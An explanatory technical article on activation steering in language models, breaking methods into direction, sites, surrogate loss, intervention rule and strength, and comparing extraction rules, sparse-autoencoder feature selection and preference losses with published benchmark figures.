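# Direction, site and loss: the separable parts of activation steering in language models

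## What are the parts of an activation-steering method?

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside the model while it runs. The weights, which are the values the model acquired in training, stay the same, so a user can switch the change off at any time. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for comparing methods of controlling a model, sorts the methods by whether they act on the model's input, structure, internal state or output. Rewriting a prompt acts on the input, fine-tuning (training the weights further) acts on the structure, and activation steering acts on the internal state.

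Researchers have used activation steering to make models refuse requests, flatter less, write poetry or keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique needs access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download, mainly those with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers usually don't know whether a result holds for much larger models.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

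A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this for each new token.

The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while a model with two billion parameters has vectors of about 2,000 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms each token's vector separately.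 An activation is the vector that a layer or one of its components computes for one token.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, which motivates much of the field. The hypothesis is that networks encode high-level concepts along a few directions in activation space. If that is right, moving an activation along a concept's direction should make the generated text express more of that concept.

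### The basic edit

The simplest way to move an activation is to add something to it:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation before the edit, h' is the activation after it, v is the direction of the move, and α is a number that sets how far the activation moves.

Suppose someone wants a model to answer in verse even though the prompt asks for prose. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, work through this case. They write pairs of prompts such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", run the model on both and record the activations of its attention heads. For each head they then take the average over the verse prompts and subtract the average over the prose prompts:

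v = mean(h on verse prompts) − mean(h on prose prompts)

This is a difference in means, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes as a common construction in the field. Whatever the two sets of prompts share, such as the topic of time, roughly cancels in the subtraction, and most of what remains relates to the change of style. To steer the model, the researchers give it a prose prompt and add αv to the activations of some of the heads. In their tests, success rose as they increased the strength α, then levelled off and fell.

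### Direction, sites, loss, rule and strength

The verse example already contains several decisions that someone could have made differently. A steering method has to settle up to five things:

1. The direction v, along which the activations move. Researchers usually scale it to length one.
2. The set of sites S, where the edit acts. A site consists of a layer, a component (the residual stream, an attention head or a single unit) and a token position.
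3. The surrogate loss L, a computable quantity that an optimiser lowers in place of the behaviour one wants to see in generated text.
4. The intervention rule, the formula that turns the old activation into the new one.
5. The strength α.

The steering vector v can be a difference in means. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents an activation using a few active features out of tens of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and the user has to find the feature that matches the concept. A third option is to train v by gradient descent, which requires a loss.

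None of these determines where to apply v. *COMPASS* (2026) notes that a difference of means exists for every attention head, whether or not the head's output affects the text. So a method also needs a site criterion, a rule or score for choosing S. The crudest is to try several layers and keep the best. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from activations, at every head and prefer the heads where it is most accurate. Activation patching tests a component's effect more directly by replacing its activation with the value from another run, such as the verse run, and measuring how much the output changes. Patching thousands of components this way takes thousands of runs, so attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the results with two forward passes and one backward pass.

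The loss is a surrogate for the behaviour, which is hard to optimise directly. A person or a second model has to judge whether a long reply is sycophantic or well versified, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that such judgements are expensive, subjective and hard to relate to activations. Probabilities are easier to work with. The language-modelling loss is the negative log-probability that the steered model assigns to a target response. A preference loss rewards making a wanted response more probable than an unwanted one. Both losses measure how the steered model scores existing texts, which another model wrote in the training data of Bao and colleagues. The behaviour of interest appears in the texts that the steered model writes itself, so a low loss is evidence of success but doesn't guarantee it.

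Addition is the simplest of several intervention rules. Clamping removes the activation's existing component along the direction and then adds the new amount, h' = h + αv − (u·h)u, where u is v scaled to length one. Directional ablation only removes the component, h' = h − (u·h)u, so it needs no strength α. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) makes a more flexible edit, h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), and learns the matrices R and W and the offset b in training. The size and direction of that edit depend on h, so a ReFT module has no single v, although Sankaranarayanan and colleagues extract one from its weights to compare ReFT with other methods.

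Under addition, the strength α affects the model only through the product αv, so doubling v and halving α changes nothing. A reported strength of 2 is therefore meaningless without the length of v. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that normalising the vectors helped those from ReFT and hurt the others.

### Methods with a loss and methods without one

Steering vectors began with a loss. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, were among the first to use the idea, and they wanted to know whether a single vector could make GPT-2 produce a given sentence. They froze the model, which had 117 million parameters, started from a random vector z, and adjusted z by gradient descent to maximise

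Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, z)

that is, the summed log-probability of each token xₜ of the sentence, given the tokens before it and the vector. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the language-modelling loss with the sentence as target. The researchers chose L and S by hand, and the optimisation returned the vector.

The group then kept the loss and optimiser the same and changed the site, which greatly affected how well the vector worked. With the vector added after the attention heads of layer 6, GPT-2 reproduced its sentences almost perfectly. It scored 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 100, when the vector acted at every token, and 99.8 when it acted only at the first. The score was 34 with the vector added to the embeddings, below the first layer, and 6.7 with it added just before the output. The loss also had more than one good solution. The group trained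 vectors from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences, and for 63 of them all eight vectors recovered the sentence, though vectors for the same sentence lay close together.

Subramani and colleagues also used differences in means, but they averaged trained vectors, whereas later work averaged raw activations. They took the mean vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, subtracted one from the other, and added the difference, scaled by a strength α, to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". In the other direction, a strength of 1.5 turned praise for a dish into repetitive text about bitter taste, while 2.0 gave a normal sentence again. These are single examples, but they show why the description of a method has to include α.

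A year later, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) dropped the training step and used the difference between the model's activations on contrasting prompts as v. Contrastive activation addition, which followed soon after, averages such differences over many examples. Methods of this type get their direction without optimisation, but they usually still involve searching for a good layer and strength by steering the model and scoring the results. This search covers a small grid and uses the measured behaviour directly instead of a surrogate loss.

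Where a loss is present, it can determine different things. *EasySteer* (2025) writes learning-based steering in a general form:

θ* = arg min E[L(M(x; f_θ))]

Here M is the frozen model, x a training example and f_θ the edit, and θ stands for whatever in the edit is free to vary. For Subramani and colleagues that was the vector alone. Bao and colleagues train v and α together, so that nobody has to search for a strength afterwards. A loss-like quantity can also choose the sites. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues patch one head at a time with its activation from the verse prompt and compute how much more probable the verse reply now is than the prose reply:

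log p(verse reply) − log p(prose reply)

They rank all heads by this number and steer the top few per cent. They train nothing at this stage, and the direction can still be a plain difference in means.

### Four published decompositions

Several groups have divided steering methods into parts, but their lists differ. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) assemble methods from direction generation, selection and application in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark originally called SteeringControl. Bao and colleagues list the functional form of the intervention, the training objective, the location and the hyperparameters. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a controller as a site, a fitted direction and a strength. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues distinguish only between where to steer and how to steer.

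| Part | Siu and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Sankaranarayanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction v | direction generation | no slot: training returns it | fitted direction | how to steer |
| Sites S | layer under selection; tokens and components under application | intervention location | representation site | where to steer |
| Surrogate loss L | no slot | training objective | inside the fitting rule | in the ranking of heads; also in "how" if the vector comes from ReFT |
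| Intervention rule | direction application | functional form | the operator "Steer" | how to steer |
| Strength α | direction selection | a hyperparameter, or trained with v | intervention strength | grid search |

"Direction selection" is a confusing name for a step that chooses a layer and, where the rule uses one, a strength. The direction follows from the layer, since each layer has its own. For every method, Siu and colleagues search over layers between the 25th and 80th percentile of the model's depth and, where needed, over whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They keep the combination with the best validation score. Their version of contrastive activation addition then applies the edit at the chosen layer, while the method they call DIM removes that layer's direction at every layer. So one has to read selection and application together to recover S.

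Their scheme has no place for a loss because it covers only training-free methods. All five methods they implement compute v from means or principal components of activations, and the earlier version of the paper lists gradient-based methods such as ReFT among its omissions. The closest thing to an objective is a filter that discards any combination of layer and strength at which the steered model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions differ too much from the original model's. The limit is 0.1 on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and no optimiser lowers the divergence further.

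Bao and colleagues wrote their list for trainable methods, and it has the opposite gap. It includes the loss but omits the direction, which training produces. The list also classes strength as a hyperparameter, although the method they propose trains it.

Yu and colleagues cover both kinds of method with the scheme v = Fit(M, D), where M is the model, D is the set of examples, and Fit may compute statistics or minimise an objective. The scheme doesn't specify the loss, so it represents methods with different losses, or with none, in the same way.

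Sankaranarayanan and colleagues state that their procedures for choosing heads are independent of how they steer afterwards. This is true of the procedures, since any ranking of heads can be combined with any way of making vectors, and they combine five rankings with three ways of making vectors. But both steps can still depend on the loss L. Ranking heads by comparing probabilities uses a surrogate, as does training a ReFT module, and the two surrogates can define success differently.

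### Why a better score does not show which part earned it

*AI Steerability 360* observes that researchers often design steering methods under their own semantics and requirements, which makes the methods hard to compare directly. When two methods differ in direction, sites, loss and strength, a higher score for one is evidence for the whole combination but little evidence about any single part.

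Bao and colleagues collected figures that show how far this can mislead. The figures come from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rates each answer on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of these ratings. It is zero if any rating is zero, so a method cannot make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often.

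On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a difference in means scored 0.297. A vector trained with the language-modelling loss scored 0.072 when α was held at 1 during training, while another vector trained with the same loss at the same layer scored 0.663 when α varied. Training on this loss can therefore do worse or better than subtracting two averages, depending on how α is set during training. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because Bao and colleagues took the 0.072 and the 0.663 from two different earlier papers, and other training settings may also have changed.

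The remedy is to vary one part and hold the rest fixed, though it is not obvious what that means for strength. Yu and colleagues compare three ways of fitting v at the same layer, with the directions scaled to a common size and α fixed at 2. Every direction therefore produces an edit of the same size, but that strength may suit some of them badly. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead search over α for each combination of head ranking and vector, so each combination is tested at the best strength the search finds, but the size of the edit can differ between combinations.

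The parts may also depend on each other in a way that even a clean experimental design can't remove. Bao and colleagues report that the best direction differs between vectors trained to act on every token and vectors trained to act on a few prompt tokens, so a v moved to a new S after training can look worse than one trained there.

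## How is a steering direction extracted from activations?

Most methods for extracting a direction start, as in the verse example, by recording activations on texts that show a concept (the positives) and texts that don't (the negatives). Several rules can reduce these recordings to one vector v without gradients through the language model, and they can produce very different vectors from the same recordings.

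### Difference in means

The single pair of prompts in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, for instance one about love and one about hate, gives a noisy vector, because the two prompts also differ in their wording. For contrastive activation addition, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore took the difference in means over hundreds of pairs:

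v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(question i, wanted answer) − h(question i, opposite answer)]

Each of their pairs is a multiple-choice question written out twice, with one copy ending in answer A and the other in answer B. The researchers record the residual stream at that final letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with yes as answer A and no as answer B. For a vector that represents corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the copy of this question ending in A is the positive example.

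In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector at layer 13 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on held-out questions from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The procedure worked much less well for sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it, and subtracting the vector lowered the probability to 0.56.

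### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out. For activations h with mean h̄, the first principal component is the unit vector u that maximises the average of (u·(h − h̄))². PCA doesn't use the labels, so it recovers the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation in the activations.

In an example with two-coordinate activations, the positives are (2, 3) and (2, −3), and the negatives are (0, 3) and (0, −3). The first coordinate separates the two sets, while the second is unrelated to the concept and might represent text length.

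The positives average (2, 0) and the negatives average (0, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which is horizontal. For PCA, we subtract the average of all four points, (1, 0), which leaves (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The variance is 1 along the horizontal axis and 9 along the vertical axis, so the first principal component is vertical. Steering along the mean difference would change the concept, while steering along the principal component would change the length. Because the two rules can give perpendicular directions from the same points, "the concept's direction" is incomplete unless we name the extraction rule.

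In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) apply PCA to the positives alone. That doesn't help in this example because the two positives differ only in height. PCA also doesn't determine the sign, since u and −u lie on the same line. Siu and colleagues check that the component points towards the positives, but that check can't determine the sign here because the positives and negatives have the same average height.

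Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies PCA to differences between activations. It pairs the activations at random, regardless of their labels, and scales each difference to length one:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

The direction is the first principal component of these differences. The four points form six pairs: two horizontal, two vertical and two steeply diagonal. The squared component, averaged over all six, is 0.63 vertically and 0.37 horizontally, so LAT would also tend to return the vertical axis. The margin is smaller than the 9 to 1 of plain PCA because the scaling limits the influence of large differences.

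If each positive is instead paired by label with the negative of the same height, both differences are (2, 0) and the length cancels exactly. This is why researchers build contrastive prompts as matched pairs.

### Linear probes

A linear probe uses sigmoid(w·h) to estimate the probability that an activation h shows the concept. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vector w to minimise the binary cross-entropy, the negative log-probability that the probe gives to the correct labels. The trained w then serves as the steering direction. Gradients pass only through the probe, so the language model is needed only to produce the recorded activations.

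On the four points, a probe agrees with the difference in means because only the first coordinate helps to classify them. If the positive texts are also slightly longer, so that their points move up by one to (2, 4) and (2, −2), the mean difference becomes (2, 1). Steering along it would lengthen the text as well as change the concept. A probe trained for long enough still approaches the horizontal direction, because the first coordinate separates the sets perfectly.

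In other data, the probe gives the wrong direction. Suppose the first coordinate is the concept plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so w points along (1, −1), even though the concept moves only the first coordinate. With enough examples, the noise averages out and the mean difference points along (1, 0). So a vector that detects a concept well may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

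### Unwanted differences between the two sets

The difference in means contains every average difference between the positives and the negatives, so the design of the data matters a lot. In the multiple-choice pairs, the activation at the answer letter also encodes which letter it is. Panickssery and colleagues plotted their recordings along principal components and could always separate the As from the Bs, but clusters for the behaviour itself appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. If the wanted answer is A in half the pairs, the letter's contribution cancels in the average. If it is always A, the vector also pushes the model towards the letter A, which would look like success on a test in the same format.

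To catch such errors, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, token position and strength before testing the vector on questions that encode the answers differently. It uses random vectors of the same length as controls.

The positive and negative examples in AxBench's training data have larger unwanted differences. For each concept, Wu and colleagues have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 72 positive responses to instructions from the genre that suits the concept (text, code or mathematics). The model they intend to steer writes the 72 negative responses, to instructions from all three genres. The two sets differ in author and often in genre as well as in the concept, so the difference between their mean activations includes all of these differences.

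### Which hidden states supply the vector?

A text of a hundred tokens has a hundred activations at each layer, so each of the rules above also requires choosing which activations to use. Panickssery and colleagues use the activation at the answer letter, Siu and colleagues use the one at the last token by default, and Wu and colleagues average over all tokens.

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of source text and tokens affects steering. They used three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry, refusing every request or giving wrong answers. Each vector came from 16 source texts, which were prompts, answers or both together. If the target was using many emojis, for example, a prompt-only source was an instruction to use them followed by an ordinary question,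 and an answer-only source was a reply full of emojis. They took either the activation at the last token of each source or the average over all its tokens. They then added the resulting vector while the model answered questions that didn't mention the target. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

Averaged over models and extraction rules, the last token of the prompt-only source gave a success rate of 0.476. The answer-only source averaged 0.198, even though the behaviour appears in the answer. Ye and colleagues explain that at the end of the prompt the model is about to produce the behaviour, which they call an execution-boundary state. After the answer, the activation mostly reflects something that has already happened.

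A follow-up experiment used sources that stop just before the target. For the concept *dog*, the source contains an instruction to write about dogs, three example answers that mention dogs, and an unfinished reply that ends in "I feel less stressed with my". The last token of such sources gave success rates of 0.625 on Gemma, 0.640 on Qwen and 0.389 on Llama. The answer-only average gave 0.281, 0.193 and 0.119.

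The explanation is hard to test on styles such as anger, because a model halfway through an angry reply is also about to write more angry text. Ye and colleagues therefore added 16 tasks with one-word answers, such as giving the antonym of "big". After the model writes "small", it has nothing left to prepare. As the explanation predicts, vectors read just before the answer steered far better than averages over texts that included the answer.

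A further experiment is less convincing. The researchers took vectors from sources with both a prompt and an answer, and removed their component along a direction extracted at the execution boundary. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma and by similar proportions on the other two models. But removing the component along any effective steering direction would probably weaken a vector, whatever that direction represents.

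Every source was tested with the same formula and the same grid of layers and strengths, but the main scores are the best on that grid, so the layer and strength could differ between sources. To check that this selection didn't create the effect, the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another. The prompt-only source still beat the answer-only average by 0.198 to 0.287, depending on the model. The choice of judge matters more, because rescoring the answers with Gemma-3-27B raised the answer-only average on Gemma-2-9B from 0.281 to 0.685 and the prompt-only score from 0.586 to 0.879. The prompt-only score was still higher, but only by about 30 per cent, whereas before it had been about twice the answer-only average.

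The results for Gemma also show how the source interacts with the extraction rule:

| Extraction rule | Prompt only, last token | Prompt and answer, average | Answer only, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of positives | 0.206 | 0.361 | 0.277 |
| Difference in means | 0.767 | 0.786 | 0.324 |
| First principal component | 0.430 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| First principal component of positive-minus-negative differences | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.540 |
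| SAE feature | 0.702 | 0.532 | 0.207 |

Success ranges from 0.206 to 0.827 depending on the rule applied to the same prompt-only activations, so on this model the rule matters at least as much as the source. With either rule based on positive-minus-negative differences, the prompt-only source does no better than the average over prompt and answer. The prompt-only source leads overall because of its results with plain PCA and the SAE features. With the mean of the positives, it is the worst of the three sources. The evidence that answer-only sources are weak is stronger than the evidence that the end of the prompt is always best.

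The strong result for the principal component of differences is a little surprising, because Ye and colleagues first centre the differences, which subtracts the mean that the difference-in-means method uses. The remaining variation between pairs can still reveal the concept if some pairs express it more strongly than others.

Execution-boundary states also contain unwanted material, such as the chat format and the topic of the last question. Ye and colleagues remove it by tail subtraction. They run the model on the final question and the unfinished reply, without the instruction and the examples, and subtract the resulting activation from the one for the full source. The two texts are closely matched because they end identically. With averaged vectors on Gemma, success was 0.288 using positives alone, 0.601 after subtracting ordinary negatives and 0.863 after tail subtraction. The order was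 the same on Qwen and Llama, where tail subtraction reached 0.725 and 0.546.

### Sparse autoencoder directions

An SAE doesn't need positives and negatives to produce its directions. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero features. The steering direction for each feature f is its column d_f in the decoder matrix.

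The decoder vector is the right one to steer with because it is what the feature contributes to the activation. The encoder also contains a vector for each feature, but *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that the encoder's job is to detect features, so its weights may partly reflect other signals, as with the probe that subtracts noise.

Jørgensen and Hansen steer by clamping the feature to a value α, decoding the result and adding back the part of h that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

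h' = h + (α − z_f) d_f

so clamping moves the activation along the decoder vector by whatever amount brings the feature to α. Some researchers feed the reconstruction itself back into the model without this correction, which adds the SAE's errors to the edit.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Researchers usually find the feature that matches a concept by labeling each feature according to the texts on which it is most active. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this method often picks features that detect a concept in the input but don't make the model write about it.

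They start by finding the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector would most promote if one sent it straight to the model's output layer, a technique known as the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

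P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. It needs no data about the concept, and on a neutral prompt the second term is small enough to leave out, so one forward pass per feature is enough.

Two features of Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are all forms of "hair". Amplifying it produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

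Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Few features had both. Steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list of 20 without a filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 when the feature's output score was at least 0.9. Part of this gain comes from using later layers, where the average was about 0.8 before filtering. The measure is also biased towards the filter, since both use the same 20 tokens.

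AxBench is a more independent test because a judge model rates whole answers. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the overall score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86 and 21 per cent. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered features with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published for SAEs, 0.191 and 0.140. The filter also discards concepts whose features score badly, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts, and a user who needs one of the discarded concepts gets no vector.

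Later work disagrees about how good the output score is. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and reports better steering on three models than with the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) combines descriptions of what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, its filter beat the output score by 30.5 per cent on a measure that combines steering quality with the share of concepts kept, and beat no filtering by 23.2 per cent. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output score did slightly worse than no filtering.

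Arad and colleagues also conclude that a feature's activations poorly predict whether it will steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen found evidence against this using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They looked for features that fire often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. In Gemma-2-9B, features chosen by this match alone were surprisingly effective at producing the topic. Their full procedure adds an output-score threshold and keeps the 50 best matches between feature and tag. The results may conflict because the two studies measure activation differently. The input score measures whether individual activating tokens match the logit-lens list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen compare activity over whole posts with labels written by people. Choosing features with labels helps, but it gives up the SAE's advantage of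 not needing them.

A feature that produces the right concept can still have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured 300 features in each of four models and tested whether statistics that take little compute could predict which features would have consistent effects and leave other features alone. These statistics predicted better than how often or how strongly a feature fires, but the most useful one differed between models. In GPT-2-small it was how crowded a feature's decoder vector is by similar ones, while in Pythia-70M a feature's direct effect on output tokens best predicted disturbance to other features. A rule for choosing clean features in one model may therefore need refitting for another.

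### A direction from a change in the weights

All the contrastive methods compare two sets of texts in one model. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compare two versions of a model on the same text. They first fine-tune the model to show a behaviour, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W in place and trains a small correction ΔW. They then imagine turning this correction up gradually from zero, so that the weights are W + sΔW, and ask how the hidden state h'(x, s) for a prompt x begins to move. The steering vector is the average of this movement over M prompts:

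v = (1/M) Σₘ ∂h'(xₘ, s)/∂s, at s = 0

For small s, adding sv to the hidden state approximates the effect of the fine-tuning. The approximation gets worse the more sharply the hidden state curves as s grows, and Kunda and colleagues bound the error using the hidden state's second derivatives. It also gets worse if the hidden state changes differently for different prompts, because the same average vector is used for all of them. Vectors for several behaviours can be added together.

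Unlike the other methods, this one needs gradients through the language model to train the correction, so the direction still depends on a loss. The correction can also capture unwanted differences in the data, such as when the fine-tuning examples are longer or more formal than the model's usual replies.

Kunda and colleagues trained steering for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), using about 10,000 examples of each. They tested every combination of the three at a single layer and used classifiers to detect each style. Averaged over three models, first-order steering produced the requested styles 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.4 per cent for contrastive activation addition and 24.1 per cent for a principal component of differences. A version that adjusts the combined weight corrections to reduce curvature reached 46.4 per cent.

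Most of first-order steering's advantage comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where it scored 55.4 per cent and contrastive activation addition scored 24.5. On Mistral-7B, the scores were 40.7 and 31.6, and the principal component scored 37.9. On Gemma-4-E2B, first-order steering scored 31.8 and contrastive activation addition 26.2. The other methods used the settings recommended in their original papers, mostly for other models, so some of the gap may come from badly chosen steering strengths. The classifiers also check only whether a style is present, not how readable the answers are.

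## What can a surrogate loss optimise in place of the desired behaviour?

Each rating of the behaviour itself requires new replies. Bao and colleagues point out that choosing only the strength this way takes hundreds of replies for every vector. Nobody can search over all the coordinates of v this way without knowing which changes to v raise the rating.

Ordinary gradient descent can't optimise the rating directly, because the model writes a reply by picking discrete tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, a tiny change to the steering vector v shifts the probabilities slightly but usually leaves every pick the same, so the rating doesn't change and its gradient is zero. A slightly larger change alters one token, and the rest of the reply may then change too. A surrogate loss avoids this problem by using a quantity that varies smoothly with v, such as the probability of an existing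 reply.

### The probability of a target reply

The most common surrogate is the language-modelling loss, which sums −log p_v over the tokens of a target reply that shows the concept, where p_v is the probability under the steered model. Training requires only instructions paired with target replies, without negative examples. Gradient descent can train v alone, v together with α, or the matrices of a ReFT module. The model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the target reply instead of its own (teacher forcing), so one forward pass gives every term of the sum.

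Teacher forcing also lets the loss fall without much change in behaviour. If a target reply about baking bread mentions the Golden Gate Bridge halfway through, only a token or two test whether the model brings up the bridge. After "Golden", even an unsteered model gives "Gate" a high probability, and most other tokens are about bread. Because the loss gives every token equal weight, a vector can lower it by making the model imitate the tone and sentence length of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote AxBench's targets. Bao and colleagues add that the AxBench training data represent only the concept, not the trade-off between including it and following the instruction.

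*AxBench* also introduced ReFT-r1, which gives the vector a second job. Each token i gets a detection score sᵢ = ReLU(v·hᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the average of the k highest scores sets the size of the edit. The loss becomes

L = L_LM + λ Σ |sᵢ|, summed over the tokens outside the top k

where L_LM is the language-modelling loss and λ is a weight chosen in advance. The extra term pushes most scores towards zero, so that v can detect the concept as well as produce it. This seems to make little difference to steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained vectors at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and 9B with the language-modelling loss alone and got overall scores of 0.504 and 0.633. The published scores for ReFT-r1 are 0.509 and 0.630.

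Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, train v on a single example to make one chosen continuation more probable, or one unwanted continuation less probable. This removes the contrastive dataset, and with it the unwanted differences between positives and negatives. But one example hardly constrains a vector with thousands of coordinates. A near-zero loss on one reply may mean only that v encodes that reply, as the vectors of Subramani and colleagues encoded single sentences.

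Dunefsky and Cohan used one-shot vectors to study how an instruction-tuned model that has just written fictitious information can recover and return to the truth. They found that the ability to recover did not depend on whether the model stated outright that the information was false. A loss that targets such a statement would therefore optimise something separable from recovery, although the two look closely related in the text.

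### The preference for one reply over another

A preference loss uses pairs of replies to the same instruction, a wanted reply y⁺ that shows the concept and an ordinary reply y⁻ that doesn't. The loss depends on the difference between the two replies, so it doesn't reward anything they share, such as being good answers about bread.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). It compares the steered probabilities p_v with the original model's probabilities p:

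Δ = log [p_v(y⁺)/p(y⁺)] − log [p_v(y⁻)/p(y⁻)]

L = −log σ(dβΔ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, β is a constant (commonly 0.1), and d is +1 when training adds the vector and −1 when training subtracts it. When d = −1, the two replies swap roles, so training yields a single vector that produces the concept in one direction and suppresses it in the other.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that the comparison with the original model is a mistake when that model is very unlikely to produce the desired behaviour, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They suspect that the comparison keeps the steered model too close to the original.

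For example, suppose the original model gives the wanted reply a log-probability of −200 and the ordinary reply −100. Steering raises the first to −150 and lowers the second to −110. Then Δ is 50 + 10 = 60, βΔ is 6, and the loss is 0.0025, so further training can barely reduce it. Yet the ordinary reply is still e⁴⁰ times as probable as the wanted one, because steering has only narrowed the gap in log-probability from 100 to 40.

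Wu and colleagues therefore propose reference-free preference steering (RePS). It builds on SimPO, a preference loss that drops the original model from the comparison and divides each log-probability by the length of the reply:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y⁺|) log p_v(y⁺) − (1/|y⁻|) log p_v(y⁻)

β⁺ = max(log p(y⁻) − log p(y⁺), 1)

The original model now appears only in the weight β⁺, which is larger when the wanted reply was less likely before steering. If both replies in the example have 100 tokens, β⁺ is 100 and Δ⁺ is −150 + 1.1, or about −149. The loss −log σ(Δ⁺) is then about 149, so training continues.

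In this example, the formula also gives the wanted reply a hundred times as much weight as the ordinary one. For pairs like this, the first half of RePS is nearly a language-modelling loss on y⁺, with more weight on the examples to which the original model assigns the lowest probability.

The second half of RePS differs more clearly. Instead of adding the vector, it removes the activation's component along v wherever that component is positive:

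h' = h − (ReLU(h·v)/‖v‖²) v

and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary reply after the removal. One direction then has to serve for both adding and removing the concept. For ReFT and LoRA, which have no single direction to remove, Wu and colleagues use negative strengths instead.

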